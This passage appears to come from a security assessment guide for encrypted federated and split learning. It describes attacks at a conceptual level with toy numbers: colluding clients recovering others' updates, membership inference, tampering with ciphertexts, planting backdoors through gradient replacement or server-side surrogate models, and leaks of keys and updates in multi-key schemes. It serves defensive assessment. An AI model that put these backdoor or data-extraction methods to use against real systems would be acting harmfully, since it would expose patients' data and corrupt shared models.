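Suppose three hospitals have 100, 200 and 100 patients, and the first two collude. For one weight in the model, they sent 0.2 and 0.5, and the average, weighted by number of patients, came back as 0.5. The third hospital must have sent (400 · 0.5 − 100 · 0.2 − 200 · 0.5) / 100 = 0.8. The colluders can do this for every weight in every round, then run gradient inversion on the result as if there had been no encryption. If they don't know how many patients the third hospital has, that number is the only unknown for the entire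 model, and they can try plausible values.

Threshold HE doesn't prevent this, because the clients are supposed to decrypt the average. If two hospitals were honest, the colluders would learn only those two hospitals' combined update, so the protection depends on how many clients stay honest, however strong the encryption is.

Small auxiliary values need the same scrutiny as the model. HE-OFT weights each client's contribution to a class by its number of examples of that class, and must divide by the total. If the clients decrypted the totals, all but one of them could together subtract their own counts and learn, for example, how many patients with each diagnosis the last hospital has. Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü therefore have the server compute the division under encryption. This takes 4.21 seconds with ten clients and happens once per training run, so preventing the disclosure adds little time.

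### Recognising training records

A decrypted model or update can also reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. This is called membership inference, and it does harm when membership is sensitive, as in a study of patients with one disease. The attack works because models tend to fit their training examples better than others.

Repeated observation makes the attack much stronger. Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü cite an attack that combines a client's updates from many rounds and recognises 25.3% of the training records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. From a single snapshot it recognises 0.18%, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing. These numbers will differ with the data, the model and the number of rounds. An encrypted averaging protocol hides the individual updates from the server, but colluding clients obtain them by subtracting their own contributions in each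 round.

Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü use the figures to justify a single upload per client, and they also measured what a model would leak if HE-OFT released it. On CIFAR-100, an attacker could recognise 7.2% to 8.5% of the members while misidentifying 1% of non-members as members. On three text tasks, an attacker using what HE-OFT actually discloses did almost no better than guessing. They attacked HE-OFT only on text, so the comparison leaves out CIFAR-100, where the released model leaked most.

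Labels also reveal something about the model. If HE-OFT returned the score for every class, a client could recover the shared head exactly from 769 answers by solving linear equations. When it returns only the winning label, a client needs 16 to 260 times as many answers, or roughly 12,000 to 200,000, to build a copy that agrees with the head 90% of the time. Any limit on queries has to count colluding clients together, since they can pool their answers. Returning only the label instead of the scores also increases the time per query from 2.6 to 443.1 seconds, for four classes on one processor core.

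### What differential privacy adds

Encryption can't make a decrypted result less informative, but the noise that differential privacy adds can. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Let S contain the results that would lead an attacker to say "this record was in the training data". The definition then becomes a limit on membership inference:

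share of members recognised ≤ e^ε · share of non-members accused + δ

If the attacker wrongly flags at most 0.1% of non-members as members, it can correctly identify at most about 0.27% of members at ε = 1 and 2% at ε = 3. At ε = 8, the formula gives no limit. The attack that identified 25.3% of members would be impossible at any ε below about 5.5, provided that ε covers everything the attacker sees in all rounds.

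By this measure, Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü are too pessimistic about differential privacy. They argue that it constrains an attacker only when ε is below 0.69, because they use a weaker bound that ignores how few false accusations the attacker may make. Differential privacy already offers useful protection at ε = 1, where the loss of accuracy can be small. They report that FedAUXfdp, a method that adds noise to a single exchange, loses 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 41.3 points at ε = 0.1.

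In principle, a protocol can add noise to the training data, the loss, the gradients or the finished model. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 22 systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy, and consider gradients the most practical place to add noise for neural networks. The usual method clips each example's gradient to a maximum length, then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that length. Clipping limits how far one record can move the result. Nobody knows a comparable limit for a finished neural network, so there is no useful privacy proof for noise added only at the end. Capano and colleagues note that approximation errors in encrypted computation can serve as noise for differential privacy. The CKKS error is usually very small, however, so a protocol that relies on it needs a proof that the error is large enough to hide a record.

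What counts as one record also matters. If a patient contributes z records, a guarantee of ε per record weakens to z · ε for that patient. Only 27% of the systems that Capano and colleagues reviewed protect everything a user contributes. Even a strong guarantee for every patient may leave a hospital's overall statistics exposed.

### Who adds the noise

A client that sends its update in plaintext must add enough noise to protect that update. With encryption, each client can add much less, because the server or the clients decrypt only the sum. If the sum needs noise of variance σ², each of 100 clients can add noise of variance σ²/100. That wouldn't be enough to protect an individual update, but encryption hides the individual updates.

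Colluding clients spoil this arrangement by subtracting their own noise. To allow for t colluders among n clients, each client must add noise of variance

σ² / (n − t)

With 100 clients and 50 colluders, this doubles the total variance. With 99 colluders, each client adds the full σ², and the total is 100 times the required variance. A semi-trusted server can avoid the excess by adding a single noise term to the encrypted sum, provided it has no access to the decrypted noisy result. Several servers can also generate the noise jointly without revealing it to any of them.

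Capano and colleagues compared these options on MNIST, with 100 clients per round and δ = 10⁻⁵. Without differential privacy, federated learning reached 92.3%.

| Who adds the noise | Accuracy at ε = 1 | Accuracy at ε = 3 | Accuracy at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server, or several servers jointly | 87.1% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| Clients in part, allowing for 50 colluders | 80.0% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
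| Clients in part, allowing for 99 colluders | 15.2% | 47.5% | 72.7% |
| Each client in full | 39.6% | 63.0% | 69.6% |

The model remains usable when protected against a few dishonest clients, but protecting it against all the other clients makes it nearly useless at ε = 1. An assessor should check which value of t a paper assumes, since most of the federated systems in the review that add noise to gradients ignore collusion.

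The best accuracy requires either trusting one server or doing more computation. A training step took 0.25 seconds when the clients added partial noise and 3.11 seconds when servers generated the noise jointly. Clients can also pick noise terms from an encrypted list so that they can't subtract the noise later, but the overhead grows with the number of clients and the length of the list.

Clipping takes most of the time when the servers also compute the gradients under encryption. In a test with two servers holding secret shares of the data, one batch of 500 examples took 6.5 seconds without differential privacy and 1,237 seconds with it, because the servers had to process the examples one by one and clip each gradient without seeing it. Capano and colleagues focus on clients that hold the same features for different people, so their accuracy figures don't carry over directly to split or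 vertical learning.

### Adding noise only to decrypted copies

Adding noise in every round does lasting damage, because each round starts from a model that the previous round's noise has disturbed. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that keeps noise out of training. The global model stays encrypted, the clients train on it under encryption, and decryption requires all of them. When the clients want to check the model's progress, the server copies the encrypted model and adds Gaussian noise to the copy, which the clients then decrypt. Training continues from the original. The final model also gets noise before its release, and people can then query it without limit. Adding noise to each prediction instead would use up more of the privacy budget with every query.

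Yıldırım and colleagues trained a network on handwritten characters for 500 rounds, with 5 of 100 clients taking part in each. They compared this training with ordinary federated learning in which clients add noise to every update.

| Noise level | Protocol | Test loss | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Noise in every update | 1.00 | 9.13 |
| 0.02 | Encrypted training, noisy copy decrypted every round | 0.86 | 8.43 |
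| 0.02 | Encrypted training, only the final model decrypted | 0.86 | 6.02 |
| 0.07 | Noise in every update | 2.37 | 7.26 |
| 0.07 | Encrypted training, only the final model decrypted | 1.09 | 4.32 |

The encrypted protocol is better on both measures, particularly at the higher noise level. One reason is that colluding clients never see their own updates in plaintext, so they can't subtract them from the average to isolate the honest client's update. The noise also hides more. Its variance in the average is the same under both protocols, but relative to one client's contribution it is five times as large as the noise on an isolated update.

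These values of ε are estimates from membership attacks, not proved limits. A better attack could reveal a larger ε, and the algorithms include no clipping from which to derive a bound. Part of the improvement comes from having the server add the noise instead of the clients, which doesn't require encrypted training. The server knows the noise and could subtract it from a decrypted copy if a single client helped, though the main analysis assumes no such collusion.

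Yıldırım and colleagues needed 4,000 training runs to estimate ε, so they trained in plaintext, then simulated the errors that CKKS and polynomial approximations would introduce. With these errors, the loss was slightly higher than in plaintext in early rounds and almost the same later. This supports their accuracy figures, but running time remains a serious obstacle to training under encryption. They cite a report that encrypted federated training of a single convolutional network on CIFAR-10 can take up to a week.

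## Testing whether altered ciphertexts can change what the model learns

An attacker may want to change the trained model rather than read data, and doesn't need the key to do so. In the toy example, the server shifted the client's answer by ten without learning any of the client's numbers. If the altered ciphertext holds a gradient or a weight, the change enters the model and later training steps build on it. IND-CPA doesn't rule out such changes, and a proof for semi-honest parties applies only if nobody tries to make them.

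### Changes that need no key

In the heartbeat example, the weight gradient for one activation was (0.2, −0.5, 0.3), one number for each of three classes. Suppose a server holds this gradient in one ciphertext and the matching weights, (1, 2, −1), in another. The table shows the new weights if the server alters the gradient and then applies the update with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Change | Gradient in the update | New weights |
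|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, −0.5, 0.3) | (0.98, 2.05, −1.03) |
| Add 1 to the third number | (0.2, −0.5, 1.3) | (0.98, 2.05, −1.13) |
| Multiply by 10 | (2, −5, 3) | (0.80, 2.50, −1.30) |
| Reverse the sign | (−0.2, 0.5, −0.3) | (1.02, 1.95, −0.97) |
| Drop the gradient | (0, 0, 0) | (1.00, 2.00, −1.00) |
| Replay an older gradient, here (0.4, 0.1, −0.5) | (0.4, 0.1, −0.5) | (0.96, 1.99, −0.95) |
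| Rotate the slots by one place | (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (1.05, 1.97, −1.02) |

A party can also swap the ciphertexts of two examples. In the bank and shop example, the customers with features (1, 2) and (3, 1) had output gradients of −0.4 and 0.2, so the average gradient was (0.1, −0.3). If the shop swaps the two encrypted output gradients before multiplying them by the features, the average becomes (−0.5, 0), and the shop's network is trained as if the wrong customer had defaulted.

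Paillier's scheme allows all of these changes. Reversing the sign, for instance, is multiplication by the known constant −1, and if each ciphertext holds one number, rotation is just reordering the ciphertexts. In CKKS, the server can usually rotate the slots with the evaluation keys it needs for honest computation.

A protocol can't simply forbid addition and multiplication by constants on encrypted values, because a defense may need them. *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (2023) uses both operations, under Paillier encryption, to screen encrypted client updates for poisoning.

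Anyone with the public key can also replace a ciphertext with an encryption of a number they chose. This lets the attacker set the value exactly, whereas adding an offset only shifts a value they don't know.

### A CURE server that trains in the wrong direction

In CURE, the server multiplies the encrypted weight gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from its encrypted weights. A dishonest server could add the result instead, with the same amount of computation.

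Suppose the server has a single weight w and the loss is ½(w − 3)², so the best value is 3. Training starts at w = 1 with a loss of 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, each honest step shrinks the distance to 3 by a tenth, and each reversed step increases it by a tenth. After ten steps the results are:

| Server | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the step | 2.30 | 0.24 |
| Adds the step | −2.19 | 13.5 |

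This conclusion comes from reasoning about the algorithm, and there appears to be no published test of it. A real run would give a less clear result, because the client keeps training its own last layers, which may compensate for some of the damage. The client would probably see its loss rise or stop falling, but it couldn't tell sabotage from a badly chosen learning rate.

A server could make the attack harder to notice by reversing the step only for some examples. It combines each encrypted gradient with the corresponding stored input, so it can identify each example. If it stores genomes in plaintext, it could pick out everyone with a certain genetic variant and train the model to do worse on them. If these people make up 1% of the dataset, the average loss will hardly change.

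The server could also ignore the client's gradients, design its own first layers, keep them in plaintext, and send the client encryptions of their output. The client would decrypt ordinary-looking numbers and train its last layers on them. If the server designed its layers so that any genome containing a chosen pattern produced the same output as one particular person's genome, the client's layers would make the same prediction for every genome with the pattern as for that person.

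The server would not learn any labels through this attack, so CURE's confidentiality would hold. The server would need to know that one person's label from another source to choose the prediction. The main drawback is that fixed layers might give lower accuracy than trained ones, and the client has no honest run with which to compare the accuracy.

Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues, whose theorem assumes a semi-honest server, suggest adding proofs of correct training in future work.

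### Turning one label into another

Liu, Zou and colleagues described a more precise attack in 2021, for vertical federated learning with a third party that holds the key. The attacker is a passive party that receives an encrypted output gradient for each example. It wants its network to learn a false label for examples that contain a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses.

In the heartbeat example, the predicted probabilities were (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and class 2 was correct. Subtracting one at the true class gave the output gradient (0.2, −0.5, 0.3). To turn this into the gradient for class 3, the attacker adds an encrypted 1 at class 2 and subtracts an encrypted 1 at class 3:

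(0.2, −0.5 + 1, 0.3 − 1) = (0.2, 0.5, −0.7)

This is exactly the gradient an honest active party would have sent if the label had been class 3, so it would pass a check on the range of the numbers or on whether they sum to zero. The attacker doesn't need to know any of the probabilities.

The attacker needs to know the true class, which it can infer from earlier averaged gradients. If it wrongly guessed class 1, it would produce the strange gradient (1.2, −0.5, −0.7), which pushes the model towards classes 2 and 3 at once.

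The false gradient changes only the attacker's own network, but this can be enough to change the combined prediction. In the setting that Liu, Zou and colleagues study, the active party adds up the outputs of all the networks before applying softmax. If the attacker's network gives class 3 a very high score whenever its input contains the trigger, that score can outweigh the scores from the other networks.

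Encryption makes it harder for the attacker to learn the true class, which it could otherwise read from the sign of each gradient. But once the attacker knows the class, it can still edit the encrypted gradient.

### Copying the gradient of a target example

Liu, Zou and colleagues also describe gradient replacement, which needs no label inference. The attacker only has to know at least one example of the class it wants the model to predict. Training then includes two extra steps:

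1. In the forward pass, the attacker pairs each triggered example with a randomly chosen target example and substitutes one output for the other.
2. In the backward pass, it takes the encrypted gradient of the target example, multiplies it by an amplification factor γ, and uses it in place of the triggered example's gradient.

If i is the triggered example and j the target example, the attacker updates its network with

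γ · Enc(∂ℓ/∂H_j) · ∂H_i/∂θ

where H is the network's output and θ its weights. Suppose the target example belongs to class 3 and its hidden gradient is (0.1, 0.3, −0.4). With γ = 10, the attacker trains on (1, 3, −4), which strongly raises the score for class 3 whenever the trigger is present.

Amplification probably matters because the gradient of a well-learned example is tiny. When the model gives the correct class a probability of 99%, the gradient's entry for that class is −0.01.

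The active party's own network could learn to correct for the triggered examples, since it trains on their true labels. To make this harder, the attacker can send random numbers as its output for those examples.

Liu, Zou and colleagues tested gradient replacement with ten known target examples. In the image datasets, each party held half of every picture. In NUS-WIDE, a collection of photographs with text tags, the active party held image features and the attacker held text features.

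| Dataset | Trigger | Triggered training examples | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Four white pixels | 600 of 60,000 | Two layers |
| CIFAR | Four coloured pixels | 100 of 10,000 | ResNet-18 |
| NUS-WIDE | Last text feature equal to 1 | Fewer than 1% | Two layers |

In some settings, the model assigned more than 90% of the triggered test examples to the target class while its accuracy on the main task stayed high. When γ was too large, the backdoor still worked but the model failed at the main task. Liu, Zou and colleagues chose γ = 10, where both worked well. The CIFAR results are imprecise because they come from only 20 triggered test images, each counting for five percentage points.

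In a test with four parties, three passive parties colluded, each contributing one pixel of a three-pixel trigger. Their backdoor was much stronger than that of a single attacker with four pixels.

The best defence in these tests was the confusional autoencoder, which Liu, Zou and colleagues also used against label inference. It disguises labels by mixing classes, so a "dog" might become half dog and half cat. It reduced the backdoor's success as much as differential privacy did, with a much smaller loss of accuracy. Gradient sparsification, which discards small gradient entries, hurt performance on the main task and left the backdoor largely intact.

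The autoencoder has to mix the classes. If it only renames them, the backdoor survives, because the target example's gradient points to the renamed class, which the final conversion turns back into the target. With mixed labels, the network has to produce a particular blend of classes, and the copied gradient probably overshoots that blend because it does not depend on the triggered example's own prediction.

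More mixing weakened the backdoor but made it easier for a passive party to infer labels, so an active party worried about both attacks has to compromise on how much mixing to use. An assessor should check that a paper uses the same mixing setting when it reports on each attack.

### How well these backdoors hold up elsewhere

Results from one or two image datasets may not hold on other datasets. In 2026, *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* retested nine backdoor attacks, not including gradient replacement, on unencrypted systems with the same networks and training settings. Several attacks with reported success rates above 80% on CIFAR-10 fell below 30% in the retest. One attack succeeded 99% of the time on NUS-WIDE but 7% of the time on KUHAR, a dataset with 18 classes. Some attacks also reduced performance on the main task, in one case by 50 percentage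 points. Most attacks worked best when the target was already the most common class.

The same paper objects that passive parties wouldn't know enough to attack. The active party doesn't have to tell them what the model predicts, how many classes it has, or which examples belong to which class. The paper argues that no existing attack is feasible without this knowledge.

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Is the Trigger Essential?*, arguing that the parties agree on a training objective and typically exchange a few examples before they start, and that an attacker could also buy labelled data. How easily an attacker can learn the objective and obtain examples depends largely on the application. A shop that helps a bank predict loan defaults knows what a default is, and could obtain a target example by having an employee take out a loan and repay it. A company that supplies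 data for a purpose it doesn't know would find this harder.

Liu, Lou and colleagues also show that a passive party may not need to interfere with training to attack the model. Their attacker trains honestly, records its network's outputs and clusters them, then uses a few labelled examples to match each cluster to a class. Once the model is in use, the attacker replaces its output for a chosen person with one typical of the target class, amplified to outweigh the other parties' outputs. This succeeded 2 to 50 times as often as three earlier backdoor attacks, and it still worked with 32 passive parties.

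Encrypting the messages shouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker needs only its own outputs, which it computes in plaintext. The attack would be much harder if the passive party's weights were encrypted, as the server's are in CURE. The attack also shows that a backdoor planted during training matters most when the attacker won't take part in the predictions, because a party that still contributes to every prediction can interfere with each one directly.

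### Covert attacks on secret-shared training

The closest systematic evidence on blind tampering comes from secure multiparty computation (MPC), in which several servers hold random-looking shares of the data and the model and compute on them together. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) examined protocols that assume semi-honest servers, to test the argument that companies wouldn't dare to cheat because they would be caught.

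Their attacker can do only one thing. When the servers multiply two hidden numbers x and y, it can turn the result into x · y + e. It must choose the error e without knowing x or y, much like an HE server that adds an offset to a ciphertext. Jagielski and colleagues built three tools from this:

- Gradient shifting adds a fixed vector to an example's gradient.
- Gradient zeroing removes most of an example's influence, for instance by forcing the units of a neural network to output zero.
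- Gradient scaling forces the predicted probability to an extreme value, which produces a very large gradient towards a fixed class.

To plant a backdoor in a logistic regression model, the attacker first trains its own model on similar data. It then computes the gradient that a poisoned example would produce in that model and adds that gradient during the real training. This works because logistic regression models trained on similar data have similar weights. Neural networks can compute the same function with very different weights, so the attacker instead alters a single neuron. The attacker shifts the neuron's incoming weights so that it responds mainly to the trigger, then adds a large weight from that neuron to the target class.

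| Aim | Result | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in logistic regression | Nearly 100% success on three datasets | Falls by at most 2.3% |
| Backdoor in a two-layer network | 100% success on purchase records | Falls by at most 4% |
| Recognising training records | 76.0% of members recognised instead of 3.0%, with 0.1% false alarms, in the best case | Falls by 0–2% on clothing images and 8% on one purchase network |
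| Reconstructing a training image | Average pixel off by 1.7% or 3.6% | Falls to about 10%, no better than guessing |
| Harming one group | Accuracy for Californians falls by 7.2 points | Other states lose 2.7 points |

Changing the model secretly was therefore easier than copying an image out of it. To reconstruct an image, the attacker scales one gradient by 10,000 in the last batch. This overwrites the weights with the image, so anyone who tries the model will see that it no longer works, whereas a model with a backdoor seems to work normally.

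The privacy attacks also show that tampering can make a released model leak information about its training records. The attacker makes these records look mislabelled, and because models tend to memorise mislabelled examples, the attacker can recognise the records more easily.

Part of this carries over to HE, because an HE server can shift a gradient as the MPC attacker does. The MPC attacker can add errors only to the results of multiplications, so it can't shift a bias gradient. It also can't multiply a hidden gradient by a constant, reverse its sign, or zero the gradient in logistic regression. An HE server can do all of these things, and it can zero the gradient by leaving out a ciphertext.

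However, a split-learning server is limited because it controls only part of the network. In CURE, the client computes the predicted probabilities in plaintext, so the server can't force them to extreme values. To take over a neuron in the way described, the server would also need to control the weight that leads to the target class, which the client holds. The two privacy attacks require access to the finished model, which CURE's server never gets in readable form.

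Jagielski and colleagues ran all their experiments in a plaintext simulator, on logistic regression and small neural networks. They expect the attacks to work on larger models but haven't shown it. Their attacker also had plenty of similar data of its own (20,000 records for most of the datasets), which not every server would have.

### Backdoors planted by a split-learning server

Researchers have also tested backdoors in split learning, though mostly without encryption. *Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early attempt by Tajalli and colleagues performed poorly, and that they concluded split learning was robust as long as the server couldn't see or manipulate the client's data. Three later attacks cast doubt on that conclusion.

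In *Chronic Poisoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), the server trains a shadow model that responds to a trigger. During training, the server steers the client's layers towards the shadow model, so that they learn to respond to the trigger too. The attack succeeded with more than 90% of triggered images on each of MNIST, the Fashion clothing images and CIFAR-10. The server can influence the client's layers only through the gradients it returns, so it has to alter them, which a client might detect. Pu and colleagues raise the same objection to a similar server-side attack.

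In *IBAS*, Xi, Peng and Tang (2025) give the server a "parrot" model that learns to imitate the client's layers. The server uses it to compute the activation maps that images containing a trigger would produce. It then replaces some of the client's activation maps with these maps, and the corresponding labels with the target label. The server computes its gradients correctly from the data it uses, but a fraction of that data is false.

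Dullahan works on U-shaped split learning, in which the server never receives the labels, and it doesn't touch training at all. The server records the activation maps from the last epoch and attacks once training is over:

1. It trains a surrogate of the client's layers on its own images, about a tenth as many as the client has. A discriminator pushes the surrogate to produce outputs that resemble the recorded activation maps.
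2. It passes images with and without a small white square through the surrogate and finds the 50 activations that change most.
3. It groups the outputs of its own layers into clusters, one per class, and works out which cluster belongs to the target class.
4. It retrains its own layers so that those 50 activations lead to the centre of the target cluster, while the recorded activation maps still give their old outputs.

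Across three networks and three image datasets, the model misclassified between 75.4% and 100% of triggered images, and accuracy fell by at most 1.18 percentage points. The surrogate didn't have to be very good. In one test, the backdoor worked even though the full network reached only 55.5% accuracy with the surrogate, compared with 81.3% with the client's real layers.

All three attacks depend on readable activation maps, as this table shows. The last column and the row for Chronic Poisoning are inferences from how the attacks work.

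| Attack | Why the server reads the activation maps | What else it needs | If the activation maps are encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic Poisoning | To compare the client's layers with the shadow model | Altered gradients | Fails as designed |
| IBAS | To train the parrot model | Power to replace activation maps and labels | Replacement still works, but the server has nothing suitable to insert |
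| Dullahan | To train the surrogate and preserve normal outputs | Its own weights in plaintext | Fails as designed |

Encryption could fail to stop these attacks if, for example, another part of the protocol leaks information. In the original heartbeat protocol, the server could calculate the activation maps from gradients that the client sent in plaintext. It also held its own weights in plaintext, so it had what Dullahan requires.

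The other is a client whose first layers come from a public network and change little during training. The server could then run triggered images through the public layers, encrypt the results under the client's public key, and insert them as IBAS does, without needing a parrot model. This possibility matters for fine-tuning, where clients often start from a public model. If the labels also arrive encrypted, the server can replace them in the same way.

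A server could also try to steer the client's layers blindly. To push a hidden activation map z towards a fixed point c, it can use the gradient of the squared distance between them:

2(z − c)

Computing the gradient 2(z − c) takes one subtraction and one doubling, both possible under encryption. If z is (1, 2) and c is (3, 0), the gradient is (−4, 4), and the client's next update moves z towards c. The attack works only if the client accepts an encrypted gradient and decrypts it. It would also move the activation maps of all examples in the same direction, which would ruin the model without planting a backdoor. Targeting only inputs that contain a trigger would be much harder, because the client's own data contain no such inputs.

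All of this remains untested. In their 2025 review, Khan and Michalas describe client-side and server-side backdoors, but none that works by altering ciphertexts. There appear to be no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that tamper with encrypted split learning and measure what the model learns. Nobody has shown that such systems resist backdoors either. The plaintext attacks assume that the client computes the first layers, so they don't apply directly to CURE, where the server computes them.

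### What an honest party could notice

The loss is the client's most obvious warning sign. It will probably rise or level off if the server reverses or drops every update, but not if the server's change affects only a few examples.

Accuracy on held-out data, which the client keeps back from training, is a better check but still a weak one. It has three problems:

- The client doesn't know what accuracy honest training would have reached. Encryption itself costs some accuracy. In CURE's smallest network, accuracy fell from 94.74% to 93.86% because of the CKKS error and the polynomial approximations, a drop similar to the one Dullahan causes.
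- Chance matters. With 1,000 test examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points.
- The client's held-out examples are unlikely to contain the trigger. Even if 1% of them did, and the model got them all wrong, accuracy would fall by at most one point.

A test that catches general sabotage can therefore miss a targeted backdoor. Checking accuracy separately for each class and group helps detect attacks like the one on Californians, but the tester has to guess which groups matter.

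If a server returns the same ciphertext twice, the client can detect the repeat by comparing ciphertexts. The server can evade this check by adding a fresh encryption of zero, which changes the ciphertext but barely changes the encrypted value. The client could still detect the repeat by comparing decrypted values, allowing for the CKKS error, unless the server also added a small offset. Neither comparison detects a gradient that the server replays inside its own update, because the client never gets that ciphertext back.

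Jagielski and colleagues consider random spot checks of the servers' multiplications. If a check covers a fraction α of the operations and the attacker tampers with p of them, the attacker escapes with probability

(1 − α)^p

One of the researchers' backdoors tampers with about 1.5 million multiplications, so checking 2 in every 100,000 would almost certainly expose it. They don't know how to build a protocol that makes these checks efficiently, and they warn that an attacker could probably plant a backdoor with far fewer changes.

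HE makes this worse because packing lets the attacker change thousands of numbers in one operation. At 4,096 numbers per ciphertext, 1.5 million changes take about 370 operations, and the same rate of checking would catch the attacker less than 1% of the time. In a packed HE protocol, a spot check designed for single numbers would therefore have to cover a much larger share of the work.

Encryption can also hide evidence that would expose an attacker. In the 2026 retest of vertical backdoors, even attacks designed to be inconspicuous produced outputs that looked clearly abnormal to the active party. *SecureSplit* (2026), a defence against malicious clients in split learning, likewise inspects the activation maps that the server receives. A party that receives only ciphertexts can't inspect these values directly.

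An assessor can test most of these manipulations without encrypting anything, because the operations change the hidden numbers as they would change plaintext, apart from the CKKS error. Jagielski and colleagues used a similar shortcut for MPC and needed only one graphics processor. The simulated attacker must choose its changes without looking at any value that would be encrypted in the real protocol, or the test will exaggerate the danger. The assessor can then compare the result with an honest run, which the client in a real deployment doesn't have, and measure the model's behaviour on both triggered and ordinary inputs.

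## Checking whether the decryption key can be recovered

A party that gets the secret key can read everything encrypted under it, including messages it stored years earlier, whereas an attacker who only tampers with ciphertexts may spoil the model but leaves the data encrypted. A party could get the key from another party, calculate it from decrypted results, or work it out from how a client reacts to strange ciphertexts.

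### Splitting the key among the clients

The simplest attack is to collude with someone who has the key. In pFedCKKS, all clients share the same key, so the server needs only one client's help to read all the updates. Threshold HE and multi-key HE remove this weakness because no single party ever holds a key that can decrypt everyone's messages.

Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González (2024), in *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, describe a threshold protocol for federated averaging:

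1. Each client i picks its own secret key sᵢ. All clients use the same random polynomial a, and each publishes bᵢ = −a · sᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is a small error.
2. The sum of the bᵢ, together with a, is the collective public key. The matching secret key is the sum of all the sᵢ, which nobody knows.
3. The clients encrypt their updates under the collective key, and the server averages them into one ciphertext (B, A).
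4. Each client computes a decryption share, A · sᵢ plus some noise. Adding all the shares to B gives the average, with a small error.

Even if the server colludes with all clients but one, it can't decrypt a ciphertext without the last client's share. But one client going offline also blocks decryption. Clients can avoid this by splitting their keys further with Shamir secret sharing, so that any t of the N clients can decrypt. A lower t tolerates more absences, but it also lets a smaller group of colluding clients read everyone's updates.

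Threshold HE fixes the group of clients when they generate the keys. In multi-key HE, each client generates its keys alone and encrypts under its public key. The server combines ciphertexts made under different keys, and decrypting the result requires every client whose ciphertext went into it. New clients can join at any time, which suits federated learning with changing participants.

### A multi-key scheme that reveals each update

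The CDKS schemes are the best-known practical multi-key versions of CKKS and of the exact integer scheme BFV. *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that in federated averaging, CDKS reveals every client's update to a server that follows the protocol.

Client i encrypts its update mᵢ as (bᵢ, aᵢ), where

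bᵢ + aᵢ · sᵢ ≈ mᵢ

The server adds up the first halves but has to keep the second halves separate, because each belongs to a different key. The combined ciphertext is (Σ bᵢ, a₁, …, aₙ). To decrypt it, each client sends the share νᵢ = aᵢ · sᵢ plus a small error, and adding all the shares to Σ bᵢ gives the sum of the updates. But the server also has the original bᵢ, and

bᵢ + νᵢ ≈ mᵢ

Here is the calculation for two clients, with the toy version of CKKS from the beginning (modulus 1000, scaling factor 10):

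| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key | 7 | 9 | – |
| Scaled update | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| First half of the ciphertext | 190 | 935 | 125 |
| Second half of the ciphertext | 123 | 456 | Kept separate |
| Decryption share, with noise | 863 | 103 | 966 |
| First half plus share | 53 | 38 | 91 |

The protocol is supposed to reveal only the 91 in the last column, but the server can just as easily compute 53 and 38, which are the two updates with a little noise. Weighted averages leak in the same way, because the server knows the weights. Adding more noise to the shares isn't a good solution, because noise large enough to hide a single update would also badly distort the sum.

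The leak was not new in 2025, as Ma, Naas and colleagues had already written down the same equation for multi-key CKKS in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Based on Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption* (2021). Wu and colleagues found that later applications, including a federated learning system, still used the scheme without fixing it. When a paper mentions multi-key CKKS, an assessor should therefore check who receives both a client's fresh ciphertext and its decryption share.

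Ma and colleagues fix the leak by having all clients encrypt under the sum of their public keys. The server can then add up the second halves of the ciphertexts too, and each client computes its decryption share from that sum. The share therefore can't be used to decrypt any single ciphertext. In effect, the scheme becomes threshold HE that needs every client for decryption. In a test with ten small devices, the federated model reached 93.53% accuracy, compared with 93.81% without encryption.

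Wu and colleagues keep the separate keys and add a mask instead. Each client publishes its ciphertext, an encrypted random polynomial r, and a term that decrypts to r · (b − b′) under another client's key, where b and b′ come from the two public keys. The server uses the encrypted r to build a second term, which decrypts to r · (b′ − b) under the client's own key. Either term alone hides an update, and the two cancel when all the shares are added. The scheme requires less than twice the running time and communication of CDKS.

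Both repairs assume that the server asks the clients to decrypt the right ciphertext. In the protocol of Ma and colleagues, the server publishes the summed second half, and the clients compute shares from whatever it publishes. A dishonest server could publish the second half of one hospital's ciphertext, collect the shares, and read that hospital's update. The clients could prevent this by computing the sum themselves, but they would need to receive all the ciphertexts.

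### Combining shares from different groups

When any t clients can decrypt, the group may differ from one decryption to the next. *On Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Colin de Verdière, Passelègue and Stehlé, 2026) describes key-recovery attacks on threshold schemes. According to *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics* (Largillier, Paygambar and colleagues, 2026), the attacker collects decryption shares from different groups, cancels the noise meant to protect them, and recovers the clients' parts of the key with the Chinese remainder theorem.

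A simplified example shows how this can work. Suppose any two of four clients can decrypt. Client 1 multiplies the ciphertext by its part of the key, which gives a secret number x. It then multiplies x by a public factor that depends on its partner, and adds fresh noise. Three groups decrypt the same ciphertext, with x = 300:

| Client 1's partner | Public factor | Noise | Share that client 1 sends |
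|---|---|---|---|
| Client 2 | 2 | 5 | 605 |
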